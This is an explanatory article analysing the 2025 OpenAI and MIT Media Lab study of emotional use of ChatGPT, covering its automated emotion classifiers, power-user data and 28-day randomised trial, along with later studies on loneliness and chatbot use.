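# The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab study of emotional use of ChatGPT (2025)

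## What was the study, and how did it measure emotion in millions of private conversations?

In March 2025, OpenAI and a research group at the MIT Media Lab published a study of how people use OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for emotional reasons and how this may affect them. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated tests for signs of emotion on more than 3 million conversations on the platform and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They also summarised a 28-day randomised experiment with 981 participants (the trial), which has its own paper. They found that most conversations contained little emotion, and that a small group of heavy users accounted for much of the rest. No person read the platform conversations, so every claim about emotion in them depends on how well the automated tests worked.

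### Origins and authorship

The study grew out of Advanced Voice Mode, a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI introduced in 2024, in which one model takes in audio and answers in audio. The older Standard Voice Mode turned speech into text, sent the text to a language model and read the reply aloud. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the new voice sighed, paused for breath and grew so flirtatious during a live-streamed demonstration in May 2024 that OpenAI cut the sound. Outside testers with early access thanked the chatbot more often than before and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

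OpenAI had noticed this itself. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report on the model behind the new voice, quotes a tester's remark to the model: "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought such remarks looked benign, but said that people who befriend a chatbot might need less human company, which could help lonely people and damage healthy relationships. It said it would study "the potential for emotional reliance". The company had never examined its users' attachment to ChatGPT, so its safety researchers worked with an MIT team that specialised in human-computer interaction. One of the researchers described the work to Hill and Valentino-DeVries as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find."

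Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI and seven at MIT. The OpenAI authors built the automated tests and analysed the platform data, which came from their company's own customers. The MIT authors advised on the survey questions, and both teams designed and ran the trial. Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots, Research Finds* reported that OpenAI gave MIT almost 40 million user interactions, which does not fit the paper's statement of who did what.

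*Affective use* means using a chatbot for emotional reasons, such as seeking support or managing mood, rather than mainly for information or a task. An *affective cue* is a sign of emotion from the user or the chatbot in a particular exchange, such as a request for comfort or a pet name. A user's motive is not always clear from a transcript. Someone who describes a miserable day at work may want comfort or help with a resignation letter, and someone who talks to ChatGPT every night for company may talk only about football. The automated tests detect cues, but Phang and colleagues sometimes call what they counted "affective use", which assumes that the cues reflect the user's motive.

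### The classifiers

The tests, called EmoClassifiersV1, are 25 prompts, each with a yes-or-no question about a conversation for a language model to answer. The OpenAI team wrote them after reviewing the research literature and data such as the records of GPT-4o's testers.

Five top-level tests assess the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability (openness about struggles or sensitive feelings), problematic use (signs of compulsion), self-esteem, and potential dependence on the model for validation or support. Twenty narrower, lower-level tests each apply to either one side of the conversation or a pair of messages.

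| What the model judges | Narrower tests |
|---|---|
| User messages (12) | Affectionate Language, Alleviating Loneliness, Attributing Human Qualities, Desire for Feelings, Distress from Unavailability, Eagerness for Future Interactions, Fear of Addiction, Non-Normative Language, Prefer Chatbot, Seeking Support, Sharing Problems, Trust in Support |
| Chatbot messages (6) | Demands, Expression of Affection, Expression of Desire, Personal Questions, Pet Name, Sentience |
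| A user message and the reply (2) | Inquiry into Personal Information, Relationship Title |

In an invented example, a woman who has just moved to a new city tells ChatGPT that she has nobody to talk to in the evenings. The chatbot replies, "That sounds hard, honey," and asks what she misses most. She answers, then asks for a soup recipe and gets one.

A language filter first confirms that the conversation is in English, the only language the study covers. The five top-level tests then run on the whole conversation, and the Loneliness test returns yes. Each narrower test is linked to one or more top-level tests and runs only if at least one of those returned yes. Suppose Pet Name is linked to Loneliness. The language model now receives the chatbot's first reply, marked as the message to judge, with the earlier messages as context and the question "Does the assistant's message involve the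 use of a pet name". The prompt gives "honey", "sweetie" and "baby" as examples. It also instructs the model to ignore any fiction or image the user has asked for, and allows a "no" if a message is too short to judge. The model can answer yes, no or unsure. It answers yes for the first reply and no for the recipe.

One yes is enough to mark the whole conversation as positive for Pet Name, so a conversation with one "honey" counts the same as one with thirty. If the woman had 40 conversations during the study and the chatbot used a pet name in two of them, her activation rate for that test is 5%.

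The team used that version for the trial. For the platform data, the model judged each conversation in a single query rather than message by message.

A yes is often weaker evidence of emotion than the test's name suggests. Affectionate Language also covers "appreciative" language, so warm thanks can trigger it. Distress from Unavailability includes frustration when the chatbot fails "to serve the user's purpose", which happens with many ordinary bad answers. The prompt for Expression of Desire gives "I want to help you with your problem" as an example of a yes, though a chatbot could easily say that during routine technical support. The top-level tests should screen out many of these cases.

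That screening also made the analysis practical. A conversation about spreadsheets, for example, needed five queries instead of 25. The team ran roughly 36 million classifications on just over 3 million conversations, or about 12 per conversation. Running every test on every conversation would have taken about 75 million.

When a conversation passes none of the top-level tests linked to a cue, the system records the cue as absent without checking for it. If the chatbot calls a cheerful user "sweetie" over a crossword, Loneliness and the other four top-level tests may all return no, so the Pet Name test never runs. The five themes tend to concern problems, so happy affection is the most likely thing to be missed. The published rates for the narrower tests are therefore probably too low, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much.

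The team later wrote a larger set of 53 tests, EmoClassifiersV2, which added criteria for each test and dropped the top-level screening. Because of the cost, the team ran this set only on the trial's conversations. Nearly all the paper's results, including every platform result, come from the first version.

The 36 million classifications also explain a number that went around in the press. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a post written jointly with the MIT group, described an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* turned this into "over 40 million". The only figure in the paper near that size is the count of classifications, so an "interaction" here is almost certainly one test applied to one conversation. The number of conversations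 was about 3 million. (The abstract in OpenAI's own copy of the paper by Phang and colleagues has "over 4 million", but the body of the same copy has 3 million.)

### Long conversations and false alarms

When the model judges messages separately, the rule that one yes marks the whole conversation makes longer conversations more likely to be marked by mistake. Suppose a test wrongly returns yes on 1% of messages and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false yes in a conversation of *n* messages is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for 5 messages and about 39% for 50. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional than light users even if both groups wrote the same kinds of messages.

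Phang and colleagues offer a correction. Take a conversation with *N* judged messages, of which *m* came back yes, and choose a standard length *K*. In place of a flat 1, the conversation scores

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The score is the probability that *K* messages drawn at random from the conversation would include at least one yes. With *N* = 20, *m* = 1 and *K* = 5, there are 15,504 ways to draw five messages and 11,628 of them avoid the single yes, so the score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Four yeses in the same conversation would score about 0.72. Conversations shorter than *K* keep their plain 1 or 0.

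The formula lowers the score for a real cue that occurs once just as it does for a false alarm. The score for a single sincere "I can always rely on you" among twenty messages also drops to 0.25. So the corrected score is closer to a measure of how frequent the cues are than to the original score with false alarms removed.

When the team applied the correction to the trial data, the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat, but the overall pattern across light and heavy users stayed much the same. The paper reports uncorrected scores everywhere else. The platform analysis avoids this problem because it uses one query per conversation, so per-message errors can't accumulate. Length could still affect its results, because a long conversation gives both sides more chances to produce a real cue and gives the classifying model more text to misread. The correction can't address this because it needs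 per-message counts.

### Privacy, and what outsiders can check

OpenAI designed the platform analysis so that no employee would read a conversation. The classifiers ran automatically, and only their labels were stored, not the text. The team tied the labels to internal user identifiers to follow people over time. It also used the identifiers to match power users' survey answers to their labels, but not to attach any other information about them. This keeps the text private, but a record that an account's conversations were repeatedly labeled as showing loneliness is also sensitive.

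This design makes the findings harder to verify. OpenAI published the prompts, so anyone can run them on other conversations, but outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on the original ones or compare a label with the text behind it. Even OpenAI's own researchers could not look up a surprising result to see what the user had said. Studies of public data avoid this problem. *If Eleanor Rigby Had Met ChatGPT* (2024), a study of loneliness in 79,951 ChatGPT conversations, was released with pseudonymised data and full code, so readers can check the analysis themselves.

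Nobody can check the classifiers' labels, and the team published no error rates that would help make up for this. Phang and colleagues say only that they validated each classifier on "a small set of internal conversation examples". They present the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of use and caution against treating them as precise descriptions of single interactions. They also point out that the labels correlate with survey answers. That correlation is decent evidence that the classifiers detect something real in groups of people, but it doesn't show how often a positive label is wrong.

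Later studies of chatbot use validated their classifiers more fully. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) adapted prompts from Phang's group and others to sort conversations by type of task, and had two people label a validation set without seeing the model's answers. The model's agreement with the human consensus was 0.743 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, used a classifier to sort conversations into Asking, Doing and Expressing. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that human labellers called Expressing, but the labellers put only 35% of the conversations it called Expressing in that class. Most of the emotional conversations mixed a personal disclosure with a practical request, and the classifier had trouble deciding which came first.

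The 35% does not apply to EmoClassifiersV1, whose tests detect whether a cue occurs and need not assign a single label. But errors of that size can easily occur when a cue is rare. Suppose a cue occurs in 1% of conversations, and a test catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags 90 correctly and 198 incorrectly, so fewer than a third of the flagged conversations contain the cue. Comparisons between groups are more reliable than absolute rates, provided the test errs equally often in both groups. The absolute rates for the rarest cues, such as a chatbot claiming sentience, deserve little trust without a human check.

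### The users and the survey

The platform analysis compares two groups, which OpenAI began to assemble in the last quarter of 2024. *Power users* were among the 1,000 people who sent the most Advanced Voice Mode messages on at least one day of the study. Once someone entered this group, the team followed their conversations until the study ended. *Control users* are a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users. Both analyses excluded anyone who reported being under 18.

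The control group is therefore a sample of voice users and does not represent all ChatGPT users. Over 400 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and many of them only typed. The team also chose its heavy users by volume of messages, assuming that heavy use and emotional use go together, so it would have missed someone who confides in ChatGPT for ten minutes every Sunday. The data also leave out heavy users' earlier habits, because people entered that group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, a bias that Phang and colleagues acknowledge.

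For both groups the team analysed only conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, and ran the classifiers on written transcripts. Tone was lost. A study that began with a voice that sighed and flirted had no measure of sighing or flirting beyond the words. (A separate preliminary set of 398,707 anonymised conversations from October and November 2024 did include typed chats, and allowed a rough comparison of text with voice.)

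In mid-November 2024 OpenAI also showed both groups a pop-up survey to learn whether they saw ChatGPT more as a tool or as a companion. It had 11 multiple-choice questions. In ten of them, respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" and "I will feel upset if ChatGPT's voice changes significantly". In the last, they said whether using ChatGPT had decreased, increased or not changed their desire to interact with other people.

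The survey drew 4,076 replies, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users. Power users made up 43% of respondents, far more than they would in an ordinary population of users, so a pooled average would be a poor guide to either group. Answering was voluntary, and people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more likely to respond. The survey pop-up appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so people who talked to ChatGPT on a phone and never opened the site could not reply. To compare survey answers with classifier labels, the team kept only people with more than 80% of their conversations in English, which left about 400.

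## How concentrated is emotional use, and what part does voice play?

Power users had higher activation rates than control users on all 25 classifiers. On some, including Pet Name, Expression of Desire and Demands, the rate was more than twice as high. These three classifiers judge the chatbot's messages, so the largest gaps that Phang and colleagues mention are in how ChatGPT talked to its heaviest voice users. It may have been following their lead, but we can't tell from the labels. A doubled rate can also still be low, and pet names were far rarer than, say, personal questions.

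The two groups' survey answers hardly differed. The team converted each answer to a number from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and compared averages. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. Power users also expected to be slightly more upset if ChatGPT changed. A little surprisingly, control users agreed more that they enjoyed casual conversations with it.

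The classifier gap is compatible with the flat survey results. If a few dozen of the 1,743 power users who replied were deeply attached to ChatGPT and the rest were not, the survey average would barely change. Finding such a group requires looking at individual users.

### The sorted curves

The team kept the roughly 6,000 power users who had more than 80% of their conversations in English. For each classifier, they calculated every user's activation rate and plotted the rates from lowest to highest. Each curve can therefore never fall, and the informative part is where it starts to climb. If all power users triggered a classifier about equally often, its curve would be nearly level.

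For most classifiers, most users triggered the classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. Only the top tenth of users triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than 50% of their conversations. The typical heavy voice user therefore showed almost no detectable emotion when talking to ChatGPT. Heavy use and emotional use go together on average, as the team had assumed, but how much someone talks to ChatGPT does not reliably predict whether they confide in it.

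The steep end of the curve may come from a few people who had set ChatGPT up as a companion. To check this, Phang and colleagues compared users with and without Custom Instructions, a setting for standing directions to the chatbot, and found no meaningful difference between the two groups' curves. The check is weak because custom instructions can be requests like "keep your answers short" as well as "act as my girlfriend".

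### Do a few users produce most of the emotion?

From these curves Phang and colleagues conclude that "a small number of users are responsible for a disproportionate share" of affective use. They don't say how large that share is, and it can't be calculated from the curves, which plot rates within each person's own conversations. For example, a user with 3 emotional conversations out of 4 would have a rate of 75% and sit at the far end of the curve. A user with 30 out of 300 would have a rate of 10% but contribute ten times as many emotional conversations.

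Within the group of 6,000, the claim very probably holds anyway. If nine-tenths of users had an activation rate of 1%, the top tenth averaged 30%, and everyone had the same number of conversations, the top tenth would produce 3.0 / (3.0 + 0.9), or about 77%, of the positive conversations. If they each had only a tenth as many conversations as the others, they would still produce 25%. These figures are invented, but they show that the top tenth would need to have far fewer conversations than other users to cancel out curves this steep. The trial gives evidence against such an imbalance, since participants who used ChatGPT longest also tended to have the highest activation rates.

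The same few people may not be responsible for every kind of cue. The team ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for Pet Name may differ from the top tenth for Seeking Support. Some overlap is likely, because the narrower classifiers depend on the same few top-level ones. But Phang and colleagues do not report how much, and with 25 separate rankings, the users who reach the top tenth at least once could be a large part of the group.

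The claim is weakest when applied to ChatGPT as a whole. The curves cover only people who were at some point among the heaviest voice users. If each of these 6,000 people had 500 emotional conversations during the study, they would have had 3 million in total. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users had a single emotional conversation in the same period, that would add up to 4 million. Heavy users can each have far more emotional conversations than an ordinary user and still account for a small part of the total.

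Survey evidence suggests that occasional emotional use is common. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census, before running their own trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have done so, which supports the link between heavy use and emotional use in a sample that wasn't selected for voice use. People who sign up for a month of chatbot conversations may be keener on chatbots than most, so a third could be too high, but occasional use was still far more common than constant use.

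In its summary with the MIT group, OpenAI called emotional engagement "rare in real-world usage" because the vast majority of the conversations it assessed contained no affective cues. Since this is a share of conversations, a third of people could still have had at least one that contained such cues.

### People who call ChatGPT a friend

For about 400 power users, the team compared survey answers with classifier labels. Those who agreed or strongly agreed with "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" triggered the top-level classifiers more often. Their conversations also had higher rates of Seeking Support, Attributing Human Qualities and, on the chatbot's side, Expression of Affection. ChatGPT also tended to use pet names and relationship titles with users who described it in personal terms.

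This is the study's best evidence that the labels are related to how people feel. But some of the agreement comes from the wording of the prompts. The prompt for Alleviating Loneliness lists "referring to the chatbot as a friend" as an indicator, and the one for Affectionate Language gives "You're a great friend" as an example. Someone who calls ChatGPT a friend in a chat and then agrees in the survey that it is one has said the same thing twice. The link with Seeking Support is more informative, because that prompt doesn't mention friendship. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether people confided in ChatGPT because they saw it as a friend or came to see it as one by confiding in it.

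### Did people become more emotional over time?

The team also followed power users for about three months. For each user and classifier, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered the classifier, then fitted a straight line to those daily shares and used its slope as the user's trend. They included only people with at least 14 days of use, roughly the more active half of the group.

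Most slopes were flat or falling, but a small group of users had conversations that became more emotional. Phang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the chatbot or something in the users' lives, such as a breakup, caused the increases. Some of the slopes may also be noise. A user who has only one conversation in a day can only score 0% or 100% that day, and when thousands of lines are fitted to data like that, some will rise and some will fall by chance. Phang and colleagues do not estimate how many slopes would rise by chance alone.

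Some of the falling slopes could occur because users entered the sample on a day of exceptionally heavy use. A man whose relationship has just ended might talk to ChatGPT for six hours one night, which puts him in the top 1,000, and then go back to asking about recipes over the following weeks. His line would slope down only because his use had returned to normal. The first days of a record also strongly affect a fitted line. Conversely, a woman might come to depend on ChatGPT gradually over the summer and reach the top 1,000 in November. Her line would look flat because the increase happened before measurement began.

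Complete histories avoid this problem. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses 825,000 exchanges donated by 300 regular users, who had requested their data under European privacy law. The records run from December 2022 to January 2026, and the average participant had been active for about two years. Over that time, more participants treated ChatGPT as a companion, and those conversations grew longer. ChatGPT also changed a great deal in those years, so the users' habits are only one possible cause. But a change that takes years would be easy to miss in three months of data that start at a peak.

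### Voice on the platform

OpenAI's researchers initially hypothesized that real-time speech would lead to more emotional use than typing. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 typed and spoken conversations, most classifiers returned yes 3 to 10 times as often for voice as for text, which seemed to confirm the hypothesis.

The older Standard Voice Mode, which only read out a text model's answers, triggered the classifiers slightly more often than Advanced Voice Mode. This fits badly with the hypothesis that a more lifelike voice, like Advanced Voice Mode's, brings out emotion. The reason may be, as Phang and colleagues suggest, that Advanced Voice Mode was still new and people were not yet used to it.

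The gap between voice and text also depends on what else people do in each mode. Few people dictate spreadsheet formulas, so practical tasks like that lower the rate of emotional conversations mainly in text. Someone who types to ChatGPT about work all day and about a divorce at night has a low rate of emotional conversations in text, even if the ones about the divorce are long. Because the rate depends on the total number of conversations, a higher rate in voice doesn't mean that most emotional conversations were spoken. If typed conversations outnumbered spoken ones by more than ten to one, most of the emotional ones were typed, even if the rate in voice was ten times as high, the top of the 3-to-10 range.

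### Voice in the trial

In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, an "engaging" voice instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", or a "neutral" voice instructed to be "formal, composed, and efficient". With random assignment, the large advantage for voice disappeared.

Phang and colleagues counted by conversation, as they did for the platform data, and found that the engaging voice, which was instructed to express its feelings openly, triggered the chatbot classifiers more often than the neutral voice did. Users' behavior did not clearly differ in the same way between the two voices. Text triggered the chatbot classifiers more often than either voice.

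In the trial's own paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted emotional cues by message and found more in text than in voice, from both participants and the chatbot. Participants who typed had the highest rates of emotional cues overall, most often sharing problems, seeking support and alleviating loneliness. They also disclosed more about themselves. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, especially with other people around, and that a text chatbot lets users imagine whatever voice suits them. Part of the result may also arise because people tend to put several things into one typed message that they would say in separate turns aloud, which makes each typed message more likely to contain a cue. That would inflate text's lead in a count by message, which is a reason to trust the count by conversation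 more.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speaking rather than typing. The text group had ChatGPT's default personality, while both voices had special instructions, and the voice groups could still type. Nearly 70% of participants had never used voice mode before, and many were discussing topics the researchers had set. The safest conclusion is that giving people a voice chatbot did not clearly make their conversations more emotional.

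Participants with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.35 for text participants, although the method for estimating time probably undercounts typing. They also made more small talk when free to choose their topics. Voice may well lead people to talk longer without confiding more.

### Who chooses voice?

Phang and colleagues attribute the difference between the platform and the trial to self-selection, with people who want emotional engagement choosing voice. Voice conversations contain many more cues than text ones when users pick the mode, but not when researchers assign it. Self-selection would also explain Standard Voice Mode's high rates, since someone looking for company could choose that too. The same person may also choose differently from one conversation to the next, for example by typing at work and talking at home.

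This remains an inference, because the team never observed what people wanted before they chose a mode. The trial may also understate the effect of voice on people who would choose it, since they could respond to it more strongly than participants who were assigned it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them one or the other. Those who chose the AI and got it rated its empathy higher than those who had chosen a human but got the AI, although its replies scored as equally empathetic in an automated check.

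Preferences can also change with use. Shi and colleagues went back to the 981 participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial and found that the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues had risen from 25.4% to 31.9% over the 28 days. It rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the group assigned personal topics and fell from 20.2% to 19.0% in the group assigned non-personal topics. Participants were choosing between AI and people, not between voice and text. But the results suggest that the wish for emotional engagement, which a self-selection explanation assumes people start with, can come partly from earlier conversations with a chatbot.

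The trial does not support the claim that voice causes heavy users' emotional use, which The Decoder makes in its headline, *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds*. Saying that emotional use is concentrated among heavy users, "especially voice users", is therefore misleading if it implies that voice is the cause. The phrase needs care even as a description, because the study's heavy users were all voice users by design. Voice conversations did have higher rates of emotional cues in late 2024, but people who typed to ChatGPT for comfort for hours a day and never tried voice could not have been in the heavy-user group.

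## Does heavy use make people lonelier or more dependent?

OpenAI's platform data cannot show whether heavy use makes people lonelier or more dependent, because they contain almost nothing about people's lives away from ChatGPT. In the trial, researchers followed participants for four weeks and asked about their loneliness, social contact and reliance on the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk. The trial can therefore test whether a voice or a topic affects people, but its results on heavy use are only correlations.

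### How the trial worked

OpenAI and MIT enrolled 2,539 adults in the United States through an online panel. The 981 who completed the study received $100 each. Participants got a special ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with no upper limit. Each had one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three kinds of task, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Those with personal tasks received a daily prompt such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life." Those with non-personal tasks received prompts like "Help me explain the concept of inflation to a child," and those with open-ended tasks chose their own topics.

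Fang and colleagues measured four outcomes, each an average of several survey answers:

| Outcome | Scale | Example question or statement | First average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | "I lack companionship" | 2.22 |
| Socialisation | 0–5 | How many friends the person has seen or heard from since last week | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" | 1.45 |
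| Problematic use | 1–5 | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success" | 1.20 |

Participants first answered the questions on loneliness and socialisation before the trial began. They first answered the questions on dependence and problematic use after a week of use, because Fang and colleagues wanted them to have some experience of their assigned chatbot. Any attachment that formed in that week is therefore part of the baseline. Even then, most participants disagreed with nearly every statement about dependence and problematic use.

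### Voices and topics

Fang and colleagues predicted each person's final score from their first score, mode, task, daily time, age and gender. The table gives the differences in points on each scale. For daily time, this is the difference associated with one standard deviation more use.

| | Loneliness | Socialisation | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.040 | 0.012 | −0.074 | −0.029 |
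| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.034 | 0.030 | −0.114 | −0.041 |
| Personal topics, compared with open-ended | 0.032 | −0.012 | −0.058 | −0.030 |
| Non-personal topics, compared with open-ended | 0.022 | −0.030 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| More daily time | 0.034 | −0.054 | 0.106 | 0.040 |

At face value, people who used either voice ended the month less lonely and less dependent than people who typed for the same length of time. People who discussed personal topics ended it slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended conversations. The differences are small. One step on one of the five dependence questions changes a person's score by 0.2, so the engaging voice's advantage in dependence equals about half a step on one question.

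Most of the differences between modes and topics may also be due to chance. The regression's degrees of freedom imply 4,905 rows of data for 981 people, so the analysis apparently counted each person five times. That would make the standard errors too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. After correcting for this, the lower dependence among users of the engaging voice would still be statistically significant and their lower problematic use would be borderline, but no other effect of mode or topic would be significant. Fang and colleagues also fitted a model to all the weekly surveys and found no significant effect of mode or topic on any outcome.

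Holding time constant is also a problem, because participants with the engaging voice talked for about 1.8 minutes a day longer than those with text, and longer use was associated with more dependence. Without that adjustment, the engaging voice's effect on dependence would shrink from −0.11 to roughly −0.04. The smaller figure is a better guide to what happens when a company offers people a voice chatbot and lets them use it as they like.

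Fang and colleagues report that the advantages of voice faded with longer use, but their figures show this mainly for the neutral voice. At average use, people with the neutral voice had slightly less problematic use than people with text. The gap closed at about 8 minutes a day and reversed beyond that. Socialisation also fell more steeply with longer use for the neutral voice than for text. Neither pattern would be significant with the larger errors. The engaging voice's advantage hardly changed with longer use. Personal topics no longer differed significantly from open-ended conversation at longer use.

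### Time spent

Participants who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, less social and more dependent than lighter users with the same starting scores, and they reported more problematic use. All four links would remain significant with the larger standard errors.

The differences linked to heavier use are modest for most people. The average participant spent 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 minutes, judging by the margins of error in the comparison of modes. Someone who spent 15 minutes a day would score about 0.4 points higher on dependence than the average participant, if the relationship is linear. The heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes a day, far less than the hours some people spend with chatbots daily.

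"Lonelier" here means lonelier than lighter users. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, so some heavy users may have improved less than others. The link with loneliness is the least certain of the four. When Fang and colleagues added personality, trust in the chatbot and many other characteristics to the model, this link dropped to 0.01 and was no longer significant, while the other three links remained. Some of the added characteristics, such as trust, came from the final survey and could result from heavy use, so the extra controls may have removed part of a real effect.

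Phang and colleagues also sorted participants into tenths by total time using ChatGPT. In the highest tenths, socialisation fell significantly, and dependence and problematic use rose. They do not report a similar change in loneliness. The most common condition in the top tenth was the engaging voice with no set topic. Since the researchers assigned the conditions at random, this suggests that an expressive voice and a free choice of topic can lead people to talk longer. It doesn't show whether the extra time harms them.

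### Which came first?

Phang and colleagues give three correlations that seem to contradict each other:

- Participants who started with less social contact used ChatGPT more (*r* = −0.09).
- Participants who used ChatGPT more lost more social contact (*r* = −0.217).
- Participants who started with less social contact nevertheless tended to gain some (*r* = −0.069).

(The text of the paper describes the last figure as a correlation between use and change, apparently by mistake.)

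The correlations are too weak to conclude that the people who started with the least contact used ChatGPT most and therefore lost the most contact. Starting contact and ChatGPT use share under 1% of their variation (the square of their correlation, −0.09), while ChatGPT use and later change in contact share under 5% (the square of −0.217). If starting contact affected later change only through ChatGPT use, the correlation between them would be about −0.09 × −0.217, or +0.02, which a small opposing effect would be enough to reverse.

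Because of regression to the mean, people who start with low scores tend to rise and people who start with high scores tend to fall, even if nobody's true level changes. Suppose a woman with a stable social life fills in the first survey after a quiet week, when she has heard from only one friend. A month later she answers after an ordinary week, and her score rises although nothing in her life has changed. Let her true level be *T* and her two scores *T* + *e*₀ and *T* + *e*₁, where the errors are independent of each other and of *T*. Her measured change is *e*₁ − *e*₀. Across people, the covariance of this change with the first score is −Var(*e*₀), which is negative. Phang and colleagues suggest this explanation, and found the same pattern in all four outcomes.

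Reverse causation might explain why heavier users came to socialise less. If a man's closest friend moves away in the second week, he may spend his empty evenings with ChatGPT. His socialisation score would fall and his use would rise, but ChatGPT would have caused neither. Controlling for his starting score doesn't help, because his friend left after it was measured. Regression to the mean can't explain the decline. Heavier users started with slightly lower scores than others, so it should have raised their scores a little.

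There is some evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots. Participants who were lonelier at the start of the trial had more affective cues in their conversations. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis of 21 papers, which found that loneliness and chatbot use predict each other. Each may therefore contribute to the other, and the trial cannot separate the two effects. In an interview for Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, Phang called the findings "correlations from a preliminary study". The article concludes from them that lonely people seek bonds with chatbots, but the trial doesn't establish that direction of causation either.

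### Who and what was missing?

The trial had no group that went without AI. Loneliness and socialisation both fell by about 0.02 points a week on average, but Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain this. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without AI if they ran the trial again.

The results leave out 61% of the people who enrolled, and neither paper discusses this attrition among its limitations. Some people quit, and the researchers excluded others who missed too many daily tasks or surveys or didn't use their assigned mode. The nine final groups were similar in size, with at least 99 people in each, but they may have lost different kinds of people. The trial would understate dependence if participants who felt themselves becoming attached tended to quit. If people who found the neutral voice dull tended to leave, those who remained would be unusually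 keen on it.

Both papers say that 28 days may be too short for lasting changes to appear. Phang and colleagues also expect that assigning topics and voices reduced emotional use, since people usually choose such conversations for themselves. All four outcomes are self-reported, and participants may have judged them poorly or preferred not to admit them.

The researchers estimated usage time from the gaps between messages, counting gaps of under a minute in full and replacing longer ones with 15 seconds. Three minutes spent typing a message would count as 15 seconds. Phang and colleagues checked the method against recordings of voice conversations and found that it broadly worked but tended to underestimate the totals. They used it for every mode so that the estimates would be comparable. The average for text, 4.35 minutes, is below the required five, so the method probably left out a good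 deal of typing time. A text user and a voice user with the same estimated time may therefore have spent quite different amounts of time, which could make voice look better than it is.

### Taking AI away

In a later experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

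The 14-day break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day break. People who took the longer break also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Their general well-being, emotional state and working hours didn't clearly change. Among the 442 people who answered another survey two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16.

Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. A chatbot may therefore reduce contact with other people by answering questions that someone would otherwise have asked a friend. EmoClassifiersV1 couldn't detect this, because a conversation about a recipe contains no affective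 cue.

The experiment is better evidence of cause than the trial's correlations, but participants knew whether they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel more sociable. Also, 14% of the long-break group dropped out, compared with 26% of the other group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this difference and got similar results. They recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

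People who had spent more time with AI each day gained no more from the break than lighter users, so the result also doesn't show that heavier use does more harm. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more, perhaps because AI had become a bigger part of their routines.

### Making the chatbot warmer

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's behaviour can cause attachment. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm and friendly. They randomly assigned each of the 2,028 adults from their survey to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. This kept the amount of use roughly equal, so differences between the groups came mainly from the chatbot's manner.

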